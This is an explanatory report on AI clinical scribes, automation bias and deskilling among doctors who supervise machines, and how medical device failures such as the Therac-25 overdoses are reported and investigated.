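American doctors spend about two hours on records and paperwork for every hour with patients, according to an older study cited by Sucharitrak (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*. An AI scribe is meant to reduce this. It records the conversation during a visit, transcribes it and drafts a clinical note, which the doctor edits and signs. AI scribes have spread quickly. In a November 2025 poll cited by Howden (2026) in *AI tools for doctors*, about 40% of Australian GPs were using one.

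Three randomised trials reported results in 2025 and 2026. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a two-month trial of Nabla and Microsoft's DAX against usual practice at the University of California, Los Angeles. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe a trial in Wisconsin in which three groups of clinicians started using a scribe at different times. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, had clinicians at Duke University try two products in turn.

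| Trial | Clinicians | Time spent on notes | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | 238 | 9.5% less with Nabla; no clear change with DAX | Scores for burnout and workload improved with both |
| Afshar and Baumann | 66 | About 20 minutes less per eight-hour day | Exhaustion and disengagement fell; professional fulfilment didn't clearly rise |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | 160 | About 3 minutes a day less with one product than the other | Burnout fell with both |

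The savings are modest, partly because doctors in the Los Angeles trial used the scribes in only about a third of visits. If Nabla's whole 9.5% saving came from the 29.5% of visits where doctors used it, note time in those visits fell by roughly a third (9.5 ÷ 29.5). But doctors used DAX slightly more often, with no measurable saving, so low use can't fully explain the results.

AI scribes have done less to reduce the work doctors do after hours. In Wisconsin, time spent on records outside working hours seemed to fall, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded the most extreme 3% of readings. Chowdhury and colleagues found no meaningful difference in after-hours work. HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026) summarises an observational study of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, 21% of whom had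 adopted a scribe. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* adds that adopters spent no less time on records outside work. Their additional visits brought in $167 a month per clinician.

Human scribes, who sit in on the visit or listen remotely, can save doctors more time than AI scribes. MGRI Blog's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* reports that, across more than 198,000 emergency visits, human scribes cut the time a doctor needed per note by 3.3 minutes and AI scribes cut it by 1.6. Neither helped doctors see more patients per hour. A hospital may prefer the software because it is cheaper. In Wisconsin, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which saved $4.4 million.

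### Feeling less tired without saving much time

The evidence on burnout is more consistent than the evidence on time. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. In Los Angeles, doctors who used DAX reported at least as much improvement as those who used Nabla, even though DAX saved them no measurable time.

One explanation is that a scribe makes the visit itself less tiring, because the doctor can listen without typing. In interviews with the Wisconsin team, clinicians described paying more attention to patients and feeling less stress. Another is that people who volunteer to try a new tool expect it to help, and no trial can hide from them whether they have a scribe. The Duke trial also had no group without a scribe, so some of its fall in burnout might have happened anyway. This problem is worse in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative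 Burden and Professional Burnout*, which had no comparison group. Burnout among its 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after only 30 days.

Doctors are not reliable judges of how much time AI scribes save them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a study of 252 physicians in which 86.5% believed they were spending less time on notes, but the physicians' beliefs were unrelated overall to the changes the record system measured. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled studies of scribes and found an average time saving indistinguishable from zero, though it rated the certainty of that evidence as low.

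### From typing to checking

AI scribes save little time partly because doctors still have to check the drafts. In two before-and-after comparisons in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient with one product and from 5.1 to 4.2 minutes per note with another. *For the record*, a review of the technology, reports that clinicians in a simulation needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft. If that is typical, editing takes up nearly all the time doctors still spend on notes, so they could save much more only by editing less.

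Some doctors make very few edits to notes drafted by software. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report that doctors in a pilot at the University of California, Davis changed a median of 9% of the words. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 2% to 69%. The doctors left 15% of notes unchanged.

An unedited note doesn't prove that the doctor skipped the check, because the draft may have been fine. When the doctors in the pilot rated 356 drafts, they had no concerns about 68% of them. They found something missing in 18%, something invented in 11.5%, and details that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9%. In 5.3% of drafts, an error could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which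 the doctor hadn't recommended.

If doctors had chosen at random which 15% of notes to leave unedited, about eight in every 1,000 notes would have entered the record with an uncorrected, potentially serious error (0.149 × 0.053). The real number could be lower, because doctors probably leave alone the drafts that look right, or higher, because a doctor can correct one sentence and miss an error in the next.

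Estimates of how often scribes make errors depend heavily on who counts them. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and had an AI model look for errors in the 565 notes. That model and a second one then tried to refute each suspected error that the first had rated as important enough. By this strict standard, 31% of the notes had at least one error. The figure was 25% without invented names and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented. Two clinicians checked 33 of the confirmed errors between them and upheld 32.

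Fox and colleagues then changed the instructions to the AI reviewers and tried the reviewing models separately. The share of notes counted as having an error, in a sample of the same notes, ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard. A hospital therefore can't compare two products by their published error rates unless the same method produced both rates. The vendor can also update a scribe without warning, Afshar and Baumann note, so they monitored how doctors used it throughout the trial.

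A doctor who reads the note should easily catch some of the errors, such as the physical examinations that two of the three scribes wrote up for telephone consultations. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the page reminds the doctor what the patient said, and they were the most common error in the Davis pilot. A scribe might help by showing the draft beside a list of the symptoms and medicines mentioned in the conversation, so that the doctor could compare the two instead of relying on memory.

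Reading the draft is worth the time. *For the record* cites research on notes produced by speech recognition, an older technology that types what a doctor dictates. The share of these notes containing a clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review.

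## Why people who supervise machines miss errors

The doctors who corrected dictated notes were good at catching the machine's mistakes, but people in other settings have done much worse. In a 2026 experiment, surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions about where to cut. A supervisor who misses an error may have stopped paying attention, believed the machine over better evidence, or noticed too late to work out what to do. Some supervisors notice in time but have lost the skill to fix the problem.

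### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of the problem, is mainly about process plants, such as power stations and chemical works, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate the parts of a job they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. Most of what remains is rare and difficult, because the automatic controls handle the ordinary cases. Operators who only watch a plant get almost none of the practice that running it by hand would give them, so they are probably less skilled at controlling it. Yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the usual actions may not work, which requires more skill than usual.

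A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer uses more measurements than the operator can follow, and works faster, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Someone wearing an insulin pump is in much the same position.

Bainbridge called supervising an automated process "very boring but very responsible", and knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. The operators may have wanted to keep in practice, or just to have something to do. People also worried at the time that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. Most of those earlier operators must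 have retired by now.

*Ironies of Automation* contains hardly any numbers, and its argument doesn't apply equally to every machine. If a welding robot can stop safely, nobody needs the skill to finish the weld by hand. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. The argument is strongest for machines that someone has to keep going, such as an aircraft in flight or a robot holding a bleeding vessel closed.

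### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. Volunteers spent two hours looking at a pointer that moved around a blank dial in one-second steps. Twelve times in each half hour it made a double step, and they had to press a key when they saw it. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

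Bainbridge cites Mackworth's research to claim that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That is a little too strong, since Mackworth's volunteers still caught most of the double steps they were looking for in their second hour. But there were 24 double steps an hour, while a person supervising a good robot might wait weeks for an error.

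Rare errors are harder to spot even when nobody is tired. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything seem to give up each search sooner. If factory inspectors behave the same way, they could miss a larger share of defects when better manufacturing makes defects rarer.

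Companies have long tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings at regular intervals. Bainbridge points out that people can copy a number without noticing what it is. Alarms catch rare events better, but someone has to notice if an alarm stops working. Too many alarms also cause the fatigue found in intensive care.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Even a fully alert person can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A surgeon who cuts along a misplaced line on the screen makes an error of commission, while a radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the software tagged the image as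 normal makes an error of omission.

In one of the best-known experiments, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested category for each, supposedly from an AI, and made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%. Sánchez (2026) includes the experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, and treats simulated reading sessions like this as a reason for further research, since they don't establish how large the effect is in a clinic.

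To isolate automation bias, researchers need to know what each person would have decided alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI advice. The advice made them more accurate overall, but they also abandoned correct judgments to follow wrong advice, at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

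Experts with more experience or more confidence in their own ability relied less on the AI. That protects them from bad advice but can also make them ignore good advice. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested cardiologists on diagnosing a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. Before they saw the AI's advice, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI identified every one correctly, yet the cardiologists' diagnoses changed little after they saw its advice, particularly among the most experienced.

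### Nineteen surgeons and 71 wrong suggestions

Morais, Godbole and colleagues tested automation bias by showing 19 surgeons 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, with overlays suggesting where to cut. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a surgical newsletter, reports that the surgeons accepted 76.9% of the correct suggestions and 60.6% of the wrong ones (43 of 71).

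These two rates show how well the surgeons could tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Psychologists measure this with the sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The method assumes that each suggestion gives the surgeon some impression of how good it is, and that the surgeon accepts any suggestion above a personal cut-off. Right suggestions look better on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The index d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. To calculate it, one converts each acceptance rate to a position on the normal curve, written z, and subtracts:

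d′ = z(0.769) − z(0.606) = 0.74 − 0.27 = 0.47

A d′ of 0 would mean that the surgeons couldn't tell right suggestions from wrong ones. At 0.47, a surgeon shown one of each side by side would pick the right one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Besides trusting the machine too much, the surgeons refused nearly a quarter of its correct suggestions. The table shows what would happen with 100 suggestions, five of them wrong, if surgeons moved their cut-off for accepting a suggestion but got no better at telling right from wrong.

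| How readily surgeons accept | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 5) | Right suggestions refused (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| As in the experiment | 3 | 22 |
| Strict enough to refuse 90% of wrong ones | 0 or 1 | 75 |
| Lenient enough to accept 95% of right ones | 4 | 5 |

Telling surgeons to be more sceptical would therefore stop more errors, but it would also make the system almost useless. To stop more errors and keep the system useful, they would need better information about the anatomy or about why the software chose that spot.

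The surgeons made the right decision 65.4% of the time. Given the two acceptance rates, this implies that about 31% of the suggestions were wrong, so a surgeon who accepted every one without looking would have been right about 69% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons who used their judgment. This doesn't mean that surgeons should stop looking, because accepting a cut in the wrong place can do far more harm than refusing a good one.

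The experiment has serious limits. It included only 71 wrong suggestions, so the true acceptance rate could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Surgeons looking at still frames couldn't move the tissue to see behind it, which probably made the task harder than real surgery, though an operating theatre has more distractions. The overlays were mock-ups with no track record, and surgeons might trust a real system more, and pay less attention to each suggestion, after it had been right for months. The 60.6% may also include surgeons who would have chosen the same wrong place without an overlay, and their errors would not be automation bias.

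Real guidance can also help. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, a pilot study of keyhole gallbladder surgery, trainees without AI identified the gallbladder's surface only 62% of the time. Trainees with AI located it more precisely and chose safer places to start dissecting. If supervisors are that unreliable without help, a hospital has to weigh the errors the software causes against those it prevents.

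### Taking over too late

In a takeover, a person resumes control from a machine that was acting by itself. The person must notice that the machine has gone wrong and then work out what state everything is in. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has been relying on automatic control may have to act without that preparation.

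Most measurements of how quickly people take over from a machine come from driving. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people ride in a simulated self-driving car at motorway speed and asked them at intervals to take control. The drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds, and were generally slower when they had been reading. There was no emergency, so some probably took their time. They also only had to grasp a wheel and look at a road, which is much simpler than finding the source of bleeding. In two seconds, the robot that removed rabbits' appendixes could have moved an instrument 10 centimetres.

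An automatic controller can make the delay worse by hiding the early signs of trouble. Bainbridge warned that a controller may compensate for a growing fault until it no longer can, so nobody sees a trend. Suppose a ventilator raises the oxygen supply as a patient's lungs deteriorate. The blood oxygen reading stays normal for hours, then drops when the ventilator can't add any more. A nurse watching only the blood reading would get very little warning, but one who could also see the oxygen supply rising might call a doctor much earlier. Bainbridge wanted controllers to monitor such unusual changes themselves, and to fail obviously instead of gradually.

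The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979 shows how long a diagnosis can take, even with several trained people in the control room. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a lamp on the panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the lamp showed only whether the valve was receiving power to open. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency supply. The leak continued for more than two hours, until a supervisor who had just arrived suggested closing a backup valve. The operators were paying close attention, and watching the panel more closely wouldn't have helped, because the instruments were misleading.

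### Losing the skill

Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task because a machine usually does it or helps with it. Bainbridge described studies in which process operators had to bring a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators did it in a few smooth moves, while inexperienced ones overshot the target and made the output swing back and forth around it. Bainbridge argued that experienced operators lose this skill without practice. They then also have trouble telling whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy handling, which makes the fault harder to find.

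The most discussed evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from Poland, where endoscopists were using AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared the colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it and in the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of the 648 after. Sánchez classes this as a signal, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

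If the fall was real and AI caused it, about one patient in 17 (1 ÷ 0.06) left an unaided examination with an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found. But the patients in the two periods were different, and the endoscopists were much busier in the second. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. Three months is also a surprisingly short time for doctors who have done thousands of colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite another study in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when this kind of AI was on.

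Pedersen and colleagues ran a trial in Norway and found no clear loss of skill. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
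| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Their group's detection rate seemed to improve after the AI was removed, mostly because three of the seven, who had lower detection rates, did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase. Among the experienced endoscopists, three found polyps less often without the AI and three found them more often. The trial still can't exclude a moderate drop in the experienced group's detection rate, since the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

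The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish endoscopists were switching between colonoscopies with and without AI during the same months, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. That would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up its AI for good, but less so for one where the software suddenly fails and doctors have to work without it the same day. The Polish study more closely matches a sudden failure.

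### Judging first, and training

Most of the evidence on remedies comes from simulators and small experiments. One popular remedy is to have people judge for themselves before they see the machine's answer, so that the answer can't influence their first impression. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), a randomised experiment with 48 participants (30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students). Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. Half gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then change it, while the other half saw the AI's answer from the start.

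The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, then lowered its accuracy over 40 recordings. It was right on 90% of the first ten, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. Participants' final answers were 81% correct for the first ten recordings and 58% correct for the last ten. On those last ten, participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer were correct less often (52%) than those who saw its answer first (65%).

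In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake was an answer that agreed with the AI. The people who judged first therefore ended up agreeing with it nearly half the time. Their first answers were no less accurate than before, but they had become less confident in them. They seem to have wrongly doubted themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

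Real malfunctions are seldom so extreme. The last block also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, so accuracy may have fallen there partly because the evidence was confusing. Judging first may still be useful in other settings and could help people keep their skills, but a hospital shouldn't rely on it to catch a failing system.

Training people to recognise the problem hasn't been enough either. Under European law on high-risk AI, supervisors are expected to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not change what they do. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, 44 physicians took 20 hours of training on how AI language models work and how to spot their errors. They then diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, researchers put errors into the advice on three cases, and the wrong advice still misled them. Everyone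 had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

### Planted errors

Neely's blog post *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026) proposes that any organisation relying on human review should mix known errors into the work, measure how many the reviewers catch, and set limits beyond which the machine must defer to a person. Planting errors is easy in a factory, where a manager can put a few marked defective parts among the ones an inspector rechecks. In surgery it is possible only with recordings or a simulator.

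Planting errors is a good way to measure an inspector's catch rate if the planted errors resemble real ones and there are enough of them. An inspector who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Distinguishing a good inspector from a very good one would take a few hundred planted errors.

It is less certain that planting errors makes people more alert. Wolfe's experiment suggests that it might, because people missed fewer targets when there were more to find. But inspectors may also start to reject more good parts. Bainbridge thought making a machine fail on purpose would be a mistake, since operators would stop trusting it. A factory can reduce that risk by telling inspectors that it adds test parts and showing them afterwards which ones they were. Neely gives no evidence that planted errors improve supervision,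 so for now the main reason to use them is to find weak checks before a real error gets through.

### Showing how sure the machine is

If a machine displayed a confidence level for each answer, people could focus on the doubtful ones. Schlicker and colleagues recommend this but didn't test it. The psychologists John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested the idea in 2006 with pilots in a flight simulator, who used an automated aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who could see the aid's changing confidence in its diagnosis stalled the aircraft less often than those who had only a general idea of its reliability.

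The pilots' result is encouraging for physical machines because they were controlling something in real time and the study measured whether they kept flying. But the result depends on the confidence display being right, since a wrong answer marked "99% sure" could be more persuasive than one with no number.

### Practice without the machine

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impractical, giving them time on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to develop fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need practice in working through unfamiliar problems, not just in following written procedures.

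Some experimental evidence supports this. In 1996, Parasuraman and two colleagues found that people monitoring an automated system in a flight simulation caught more of its failures after they spent ten minutes doing the task by hand. The experiment measured attention over a single session, so it is weak evidence about whether a surgeon keeps a skill for years. There is very little evidence from medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that few of them mentioned deskilling and none tracked it systematically over time.

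The Norwegian results suggest that a regular day of practice without AI would do patients little harm, at least in polyp detection, because experienced endoscopists found about as many polyps without it as with it. Trainees found more with it, so a hospital might want a second doctor to watch them on the days they work without it.

### How much one person can watch

There is better experimental evidence for limiting a supervisor's other tasks. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They caught only about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but 82% when it switched between more and less reliable periods, perhaps because they never came to trust it. In a second experiment, volunteers only had to watch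 the gauges, and they caught most of the failures even when reliability was constant.

The volunteers weren't professional pilots and the sessions were short, so this doesn't contradict Mackworth's finding that attention fades. It suggests that someone assigned to supervise a machine while doing other work may barely supervise it. This evidence supports the Sedasys rule that a separate person manage the sedation and not help with the procedure.

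The number of machines a person supervises also matters. Suppose each robot in a factory needs help once an hour and each fix takes two minutes. A worker who looks after ten robots spends a third of the time on fixes, so when one robot fails, there is roughly a 30% chance that the worker is already busy with another. That may be acceptable if the robots can wait safely, but it would be far too high for ventilators, or for surgical robots supervised by one remote surgeon.

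A person supervising even one machine may not be able to catch a failure that develops within seconds. Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response to such failures, whatever it costs. If that can't be done and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the process.

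## How machine failures are reported and investigated

If the person supervising a machine misses an error, someone may still find it later, after a patient is burned or an instrument breaks in use. Finding it protects the next patient only if the people who can change the machine learn about it.

### Who has to report what

In the United States, most reports about medical devices reach the regulator through the manufacturer. The table lists the main rules from FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

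| Who reports | What happened | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death that a device may have caused | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A malfunction that harmed nobody | Nobody | None |
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | FDA | 30 days |
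| Manufacturer | An event that needs urgent action to prevent substantial harm | FDA | 5 working days |

If a surgical robot freezes for a minute and restarts, and the surgeon finishes the operation, the hospital has no duty to report the fault. If the hospital complains to the manufacturer, the company must keep a record of the complaint and assess whether the fault could seriously hurt someone if it happened again. The FDA may learn of such a near miss only if the hospital chooses to complain and the company judges the fault dangerous enough.

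An adverse event report names the device, gives the dates, and classifies the event as a death, injury, malfunction or something else. The reporter describes what happened, often in a few sentences, and the manufacturer can add its own findings. A report doesn't require proof that the device caused the event.

In American factories, employers must tell the safety regulator OSHA about a worker's death within eight hours, and about an amputation or hospital admission within 24. The rule covers harm to workers, so an employer need not report a robot that swings unexpectedly through an empty work cell.

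### From a report to a recall

The manufacturer usually investigates first. It has the design documents, can examine the returned part, and can compare the complaint with others. It also has the most to lose if the device is at fault.

Outsiders often can't check the result of a manufacturer's investigation. A Reuters investigation, carried in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to data display problems, but declined to explain each one fully.

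A company that finds a fault may recall the device. As RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices* explains, users don't always have to stop using a recalled device or send it back. The company may repair it on site, update its software or issue a new warning. Companies start most recalls themselves, though the FDA can order one. A Class I recall, the most serious kind, covers devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm.

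### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 radiotherapy machines gave six patients massive overdoses. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed 11 of the machines. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents. The fullest account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), draws on lawsuits and regulators' files.

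The Therac-25 could treat shallow tumours with an electron beam, or convert the beam into X-rays to reach deeper ones. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger, because the metal parts that produced and evened out the X-rays absorbed most of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, almost nothing protected the patient from it.

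An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. On the Therac-25, AECL left many of those checks to software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, yet it put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the number.

#### Eight seconds

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return to move through the remaining fields. The screen showed the right prescription and the message "beam ready".

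The software took about eight seconds to set the magnets that steered the beam. It was supposed to check for corrections during that time, but it did so only while a marker in its memory, called a flag, was on. The timing routine cleared the flag after the first magnet, so the software missed any correction made while it set the others. The operator had typed so many prescriptions that she was fast enough to finish her correction within the eight seconds.

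One part of the program had already set the beam for X-rays. Another part read the corrected letter and moved the turntable to the electron position. The software apparently never checked whether the two settings matched. The patient, who should have received 180 rads, got an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second and died five months later.

A different fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. During set-up, the software ran through the same test several hundred times, adding one to a counter each time. It checked the turntable only if the counter wasn't zero. The counter couldn't go above 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command when the counter was at zero and the turntable was still in the position for aiming with an ordinary light.

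The investigators couldn't reproduce this accident, which is unsurprising. Someone pressing the button at random moments would trigger the fault about once in 256 attempts, and would need roughly 177 attempts for a 50% chance of seeing it at least once.

The Therac-20 turned out to contain the same software error that caused the accidents that killed patients in Tyler, Texas. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students was learning to use it. A physicist there traced this to the students' unusual ways of correcting entries. The machine's protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, so the error was only a nuisance.

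#### Malfunction 54

After the first overdose in Tyler, the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause, which normally meant a minor problem. A sheet on the machine explained the code only as a "dose input 2" error. The display showed that the patient had received 6 units of the 202 ordered, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the machine fired again. The patient was already getting up to find help, but the operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

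Operators routinely pressed "P". The machine stopped so often that one clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Until then, malfunctions in Tyler had caused only inconvenience. The operator's manual didn't explain the codes. An operator involved in one overdose testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible because the machine had "so many safety mechanisms".

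#### What the manufacturer said

The table shows AECL's initial response to each accident. A single treatment is typically about 200 rads.

| Accident | Estimated dose in rads | AECL's initial response |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Told the hospital's physicist that the suspected fault was not possible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Blamed a small position switch, though it couldn't reproduce the failure |
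| Yakima, December 1985 | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Sent two pages of reasons why an overdose was impossible |
| Tyler, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical fault |
| Tyler, April 1986 | About 25,000 in a later test | Couldn't reproduce the error until the hospital explained how |
| Yakima, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Found the counter fault after a week of checking the hardware |

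AECL also told the hospitals in Yakima and Tyler that it knew of no similar accidents, although it had already investigated the one in Hamilton. After replacing the switch logic there, it claimed that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". The staff in Yakima later wrote that this claim was why they hadn't suspected the machine when their first patient developed striped burns.

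After the second overdose, Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist in Tyler, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They eventually found that the error appeared only when they made the correction quickly, and that AECL's engineer had been typing too slowly to trigger it.

The FDA first heard about the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department. AECL then wrote to users, telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. AECL revised its plan of corrections five times, and in February 1987 the FDA had the company recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment until the corrections were in place.

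The final changes included an independent sensor for the turntable and hardware that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic had recommended an independent turntable sensor in September 1985, before four of the six overdoses.

Hospitals had no legal duty to report accidents until Congress changed the law in 1990. Before the change, a study by Congress's audit office found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

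### Why a count of reports isn't a rate

The FDA now has far more reports, but it still can't tell from them how often a device fails. The number of reports depends on how often people use the device, how often it fails, and what share of failures they report, and the FDA can't separate these three factors using the total alone.

openFDA, the FDA's public data service, lists 172,790 device reports received over about four months in 2026 in which an implant failed to bond with bone, as dental implants sometimes do, and 11,850 for computer software problems. These counts do not show that implants are 15 times as dangerous as software.

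Some events appear more than once because a hospital, a manufacturer and a patient can each report the same one, while others never appear. Citeline's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events* describes a programme that kept millions of reports from 1999 to 2019 out of public view. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) covers a study that found an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events, after the FDA let some companies send incomplete, inaccurate or late information.

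The FDA is moving device reports from its old database, MAUDE, to a new system that covers all the products it regulates. In *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects the new system to make reports easier to chart and compare, but also easier to misread. Manufacturers' reporting duties stay the same.

### Fourteen years of surgical robot reports

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) covers 10,624 reports about surgical robots that the FDA received from 2000 to 2013, when nearly all such robots were da Vincis. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Manufacturers and distributors sent 98% of the reports, so these counts depend heavily on their reporting habits.

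The table shows the main types of malfunction. The last two columns count only events that the reporter classed as an injury or a death.

| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Instruments sparked, or their insulating covers failed | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
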